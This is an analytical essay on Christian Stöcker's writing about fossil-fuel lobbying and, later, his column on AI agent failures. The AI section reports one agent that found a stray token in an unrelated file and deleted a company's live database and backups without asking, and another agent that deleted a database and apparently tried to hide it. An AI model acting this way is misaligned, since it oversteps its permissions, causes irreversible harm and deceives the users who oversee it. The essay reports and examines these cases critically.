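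He writes that for years companies, especially American ones, paid for campaigns to hide what burning fossil fuels does to the climate. They had scientists attacked, bought studies and faked public support. Open denial has since become embarrassing, so the industry's allies now cast doubt on the remedies. He draws on psychology to explain why this works. People are less willing to change their behaviour when the consequences seem far away, and they prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Even slight uncertainty strengthens both tendencies, so lobbyists can succeed by prolonging the argument without winning it.

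To classify the tactics he uses a paper that appeared in the journal Global Sustainability in 2020. It describes four kinds of argument for delay:

- Climate change can no longer be stopped.
- Others should act first.
- Small or purely technical changes will be enough.
- Change will hurt too much.

Stöcker found nearly all of them in the German debate of 2023. The Christian Democrat Jens Spahn pointed out on a talk show that Germany causes only 2 percent of global emissions, and promoted carbon storage, synthetic fuels and nuclear fusion in the same programme. Politicians from his party and from the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) complained both that heat pumps were becoming cheap too quickly for German manufacturers and that they were too expensive for consumers.

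Such a list identifies arguments but not the motives behind them. Someone who says a new heating system costs too much may be stalling or may be unable to afford one. Stöcker tends to assume that politicians, at least, are stalling.

His evidence is strongest where he can cite documents. In a letter that became public during the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, urged member states to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions. The summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran the state oil company Adnoc. In Germany, the members of the gas lobby group Zukunft Gas included Shell, TotalEnergies and nearly 100 municipal utilities and regional energy suppliers, whose customers were therefore helping to pay for its campaigns. Twenty-one had left by mid-October 2023, after criticism from groups such as LobbyControl.

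The case of Frank Schäffler is more contentious. In April 2023 Schäffler, an FDP member of parliament, led a revolt against a law to phase out new gas and oil heating, and his party withdrew from a compromise it had already accepted. His motion also called for heating to enter emissions trading sooner, which would have made gas more expensive. The party leader, Christian Lindner, removed that part as no longer feasible. Stöcker sees this as a familiar manoeuvre in which politicians reject one measure in favour of another and then find that the other is impossible too.

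Stöcker also links Schäffler to the Atlas Network, an international alliance of free-market think tanks that has received money from ExxonMobil and the American industrialist Charles Koch. Schäffler founded a member institute, Prometheus, in 2013 and says only that "a few family businesses" fund it. When Stöcker set out the parallels in his column, Schäffler and some libertarian friends called it a "dishonourable attack on dissenters" in a podcast episode. Stöcker replies that he was simply reporting facts.

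That reply addresses whether the links are accurate, but not what they prove. Stöcker traces no oil money to Schäffler in the article, and a committed libertarian might oppose a heating law without such funding. Stöcker writes that belief in unregulated markets is at the core of the Atlas Network, but he also insists that the conflict is mainly about business models, not ideology. Ideology may drive some people and business interests others, but he does not say how to tell them apart.

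A similar problem affects his largest claim, that lobbying is the reason the world has not moved away from fossil fuels faster. In *Das Experiment sind wir* he held that only a controlled experiment can show that one thing causes another, but nobody can rerun the past forty years without the oil lobby. He makes a good case that the lobby slowed the change. Cheap fuel, habit and the short-sightedness he described in 2020 would have slowed it too, and he cannot measure how much each contributed.

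### What does he want done?

Stöcker argues that virtuous customers or companies cannot solve the problem. In early 2020 the head of Lufthansa, Carsten Spohr, complained that only 1 or 2 percent of passengers paid for even the cheapest way to offset their flights. The airline was asking €360 extra for sustainable fuel on a flight from Frankfurt to New York. Stöcker considers it rational for a passenger not to pay this alone, and for an airline with foreign competitors not to pay it either. He concludes that governments have to change the price for everyone.

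Stöcker cites the Federal Environment Agency's estimate that a tonne of CO2 does €809 worth of damage, and says a carbon tax should cover at least part of this. He also cites an expert commission set up by the World Bank, which in 2017 recommended a price of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030. The agency's estimate of the harm depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people in the distant future. The commission, by contrast, looked for the price that would meet the Paris climate targets if other policies helped.

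He wants governments to spend carbon tax revenue on clean transport, renewable energy and support for poorer households. He uses France as an example of what to avoid. Only €7.2 billion of the €34 billion that its carbon tax was supposed to raise in 2018 was for environmental measures.

The rest of the programme is to stop subsidising fossil fuels, leave most of the remaining reserves in the ground and run as much as possible on electricity from wind and sun. He dismisses synthetic fuel for cars as a delaying tactic but wants it for ships and aircraft. Germany has too little renewable power to spare for making it, so sunny and windy countries could do so, ideally with German technology.

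Stöcker is confident that renewables will win, because they are already cheaper. He cites researchers from Exeter and University College London who concluded in 2023 that solar power was on course to become the dominant energy source before the middle of the century, even without new policies. This is hard to reconcile with his picture of an all-powerful lobby, and it might tempt readers to wait. He answers that the lobby can still affect the timing. The CO2 released in the meantime stays in the atmosphere, and once the climate passes certain tipping points, the change cannot be reversed.

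## What does his Spiegel column say, and what does it say about AI?

Stöcker has written a weekly opinion column for Der Spiegel, titled Der Rationalist ("The Rationalist"), since 2016. The magazine files it under science, but he also writes about many other subjects. In *Glaubensfragen*, he asked what Christmas is still for. He also wrote about Frank Schäffler's links to the Atlas Network, and that started the quarrel between the two men.

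He was still writing opinion columns in 2026, including *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity*. It is in English, credited to Substack and labelled "opinion column", but it doesn't carry the old series title.

Stöcker's early column *Künstliche Intelligenz: Ein Gott braucht keine Lehrmeister* ("Artificial intelligence: a god needs no teachers"), published on 29 October 2017, is about machines that learn without human teachers (Stöcker, 2017). Eleven days earlier, DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

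In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Stöcker wrote about image and text generators and whether such programs think. AI then became a regular subject of his column. Between April and July 2023 he wrote about belief in technological miracles, competition between AI developers, the use of pirated books as training material, and the fear of a "monster" behind the chatbot's mask. AI researchers often used that image at the time to express the worry that a chatbot's politeness is only superficial, because a language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including the nastier kinds, and is then trained more briefly to answer politely.

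In another column from that spring, *Es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu* ("A tsunami is rolling towards us"), Stöcker quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about language models. Willison (2023) linked to the column on 8 May and mentioned the translated quotations, but didn't comment on the argument. Three years later, Stöcker again took his main example from a software developer's online post.

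### From crashes to actions

*Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity* opens with more than 100 robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan, China. Some were stuck in heavy traffic on expressways, and many passengers were apparently afraid to get out. The operator, Baidu, spoke only of a "system failure". Stöcker places this in a long history of digital failures. He recalls washing machines that crashed, dishwashers whose network addresses conflicted with those of laptops, and "smart" beds that kept their owners awake at night when a cloud service failed.

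Some of the items on his list are not malfunctions. He includes $2,000 refrigerators that one day started to show advertisements, probably as their maker intended, and robot vacuum cleaners that might stop working because the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. In these cases, companies keep control of a product after they have sold it. This is a different problem from bad software, and better engineering will not solve it. Stöcker passes over the difference because he wants to contrast all the items with something newer.

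Stöcker contrasts the way ordinary software fails with the way AI agents can fail. Agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps and choose the steps themselves. When an ordinary program fails, the user usually can't use it for a while, but an agent can fail by taking an action nobody wanted, with whatever access its user has given it.

### Nine seconds

His main example is Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car dealers and rental agencies. In late April 2026 Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), he had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential there did not match, the agent searched for a solution without asking. In an unrelated file it found a token, a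 digital key that lets a program give commands to an outside service.

The service was Railway, which hosted the company's data. With a single command, the agent deleted a virtual drive there that held the live database and all its backups. This took nine seconds. When Crane confronted the agent, it produced an apology: "I have violated every principle I was given." Railway later restored the data.

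Many developers who read Crane's account blamed him, saying he had given the agent too many permissions and was now trying to blame the agent and the hosting company. When someone advised him to hire a real developer next time, Crane answered that he had, and that the developer's name was Claude. Stöcker found the same reaction in February, when the Financial Times reported that an AI programming bot had caused an outage of an Amazon service. Amazon said both incidents of this kind had been "a user error, not an AI error".

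Stöcker remarks that one can look at it both ways, and then moves on to the theory. The objection from Crane's critics among developers deserves more attention. They are right that a key that opens only the practice area cannot destroy the live database, however badly the agent behaves, and that a backup on a separate service would have survived. But permissions don't explain why the agent made the bad decision to use the key, which is what interests Stöcker. A trainee who finds a master key in a drawer and clears out the archive has also made a mistake, even if somebody else should have locked the drawer.

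He also enjoys the apologies that AI agents write. In the summer of 2025 an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a company's database and apparently first tried to cover this up. It later wrote that it had "panicked" and had violated the user's trust and "explicit instructions". Stöcker jokes that agents can already simulate human dilettantes perfectly. The word "simulate" is important because a language model writes an apology as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, and an accusation is very often followed by an apology. The message is therefore poor evidence of what caused the deletion. An investigator would need the record of the agent's commands and the instructions it had received.

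### Is this the alignment problem?

Stöcker calls these incidents the first examples of the alignment problem, which theorists predicted more than sixty years ago. He says the problem arises as soon as people delegate tasks to autonomous software, which may misunderstand their goals or pursue the right goals by means they would never have accepted. He expects it to occupy humanity more and more in the coming decades, and asks readers whether they want to bet against him.

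He draws on four thinkers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to make paperclips that covers the planet with factories and wipes out humanity as a side effect. (Stöcker describes Bostrom as based in Oxford, but Bostrom left the university in 2024.) Geoffrey Hinton, who received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind today's AI, has warned of the problem for years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares it to the genie in the lamp, who gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The earliest of the four is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it in 1960.

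The genie is a poor match for what happened to Crane. Bostrom's machine and Russell's genie carry out a badly worded wish to the letter, so the remedy would be a better wish. Crane had not asked for anything that amounted to deleting his database, even on the most literal reading. If the agent's messages described its rules accurately, it broke them, and so did the agent from Replit. More careful wording is little help when software doesn't follow its instructions. The second half of Stöcker's definition, about unacceptable means, covers these cases much better than the quotation he chose to illustrate it.

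Russell has also proposed a remedy, which the column leaves out. He wants designers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, because it might learn something from the answer. This would have helped Crane, whose agent guessed when it met an obstacle.

Wiener fits best. He was concerned with machines so fast, and with effects so hard to undo, that people cannot step in once they have started them. In that case, he wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. Stöcker ends effectively by setting this directly beside Crane's nine seconds. The parallel holds for speed but is weaker for irreversibility, since Railway got the data back. A simple request for confirmation before the deletion would also have given Crane as much time as he liked to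 stop it.

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program Wiener had discussed, replied to Wiener's essay in the same journal later in 1960. He raised much the same objection that Crane heard, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. On that view, every failure is ultimately a user's or a programmer's error. This view was easier to defend when programmers wrote each rule by hand. Nobody wrote a rule telling Crane's agent to look for keys in unrelated files. People did supply the training data, the permissions and the task, but none of them could have predicted the deletion from these.

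### How stupid is artificial stupidity?

The column's title conflicts with its argument. Bostrom and Hinton worry about machines that are very good at reaching their goals, and Bostrom's paperclip maker is far from stupid. An agent that destroys a database because a password does not match may be bad at its job. If so, a more capable model should make the mistake less often, whereas the danger Bostrom describes grows with capability. Stöcker treats the small accidents as early cases of the large problem, but he would need to show that both have the same cause.

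Stöcker's view has some merit here. A person who delegates a task often cannot tell whether the agent misjudged the situation or pursued the task at the expense of everything else, and the database is lost in either case. Some of the safeguards are also the same, such as narrow permissions and human approval for actions that cannot be undone. But these safeguards depend on someone being able to judge what the agent proposes to do, which becomes harder as agents take on work that their users do not understand.

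He also says in the subtitle that AI quite often surrounds people with "bugs and bullshit". His cases can't establish how often, because they made the news for being spectacular and he gives no figure for the tasks that agents completed without trouble. AlphaGo's victories led him to warn against judging a learning machine by its current state, and that warning applies to its blunders as much as to its successes. But his forecast that the alignment problem will grow doesn't depend on agents staying clumsy, and it is the more serious part of the column.

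### Companies, disinformation and regulation

Stöcker makes no policy demand in the column, which is unusual for him. He wants a carbon tax and, with Konrad Lischka, called for outside researchers to be able to examine the platforms. Such access would make sense for AI agents too. Amazon attributes its incidents to users and Baidu cites a system failure, but outsiders have little means of checking either explanation. Stöcker calls Baidu's statement vague but does not ask who should be entitled to a better one. He also does not discuss how much power over AI a few companies hold, although nearly every incident he describes involves a customer who depended on a company's software.

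He has been more insistent about disinformation, and for longer. The research centre ZEVEDI, which works on responsible digitalisation, interviewed him in June 2024 about the online public sphere and how journalism should deal with disinformation. In ZEVEDI's *Information und Desinformation* (2024), he complains that the term was only slowly becoming as present in political debate as it should have been eight years earlier, in 2016. That was well before chatbots could write plausible news articles. Text generators make false stories easier to produce, but the stories still need an audience. In his study with Lischka, sorting software and hurried users gave false stories an audience without generative AI.

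### A change of mind

In *Nerd Attack!* (2011), Stöcker urged Germans to use what digital technology offers. He later titled a column on Der Spiegel's website *Warum ich seit KI anders über digitale Technik denke*, or "Why I have thought differently about digital technology since AI". On his blog, Strehle, a software specialist who works for Der Spiegel's publisher, quotes a passage in which Stöcker defends learning and practice. Stöcker writes that people who learn and practise properly gain more options for action and a better understanding of the world, and that learning and practice demonstrably raise the chance of a happier and more satisfied life.

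"Demonstrably" is a strong word for the last point, because people who are already content may find it easier to keep practising. The first point is much safer, and it raises a separate problem. Even an agent that works perfectly can take away its user's chances to learn the task, and better permissions would not prevent that. This would eventually affect safety too, since a user who has never learned to manage a database is poorly equipped to notice when an agent is about to delete one.
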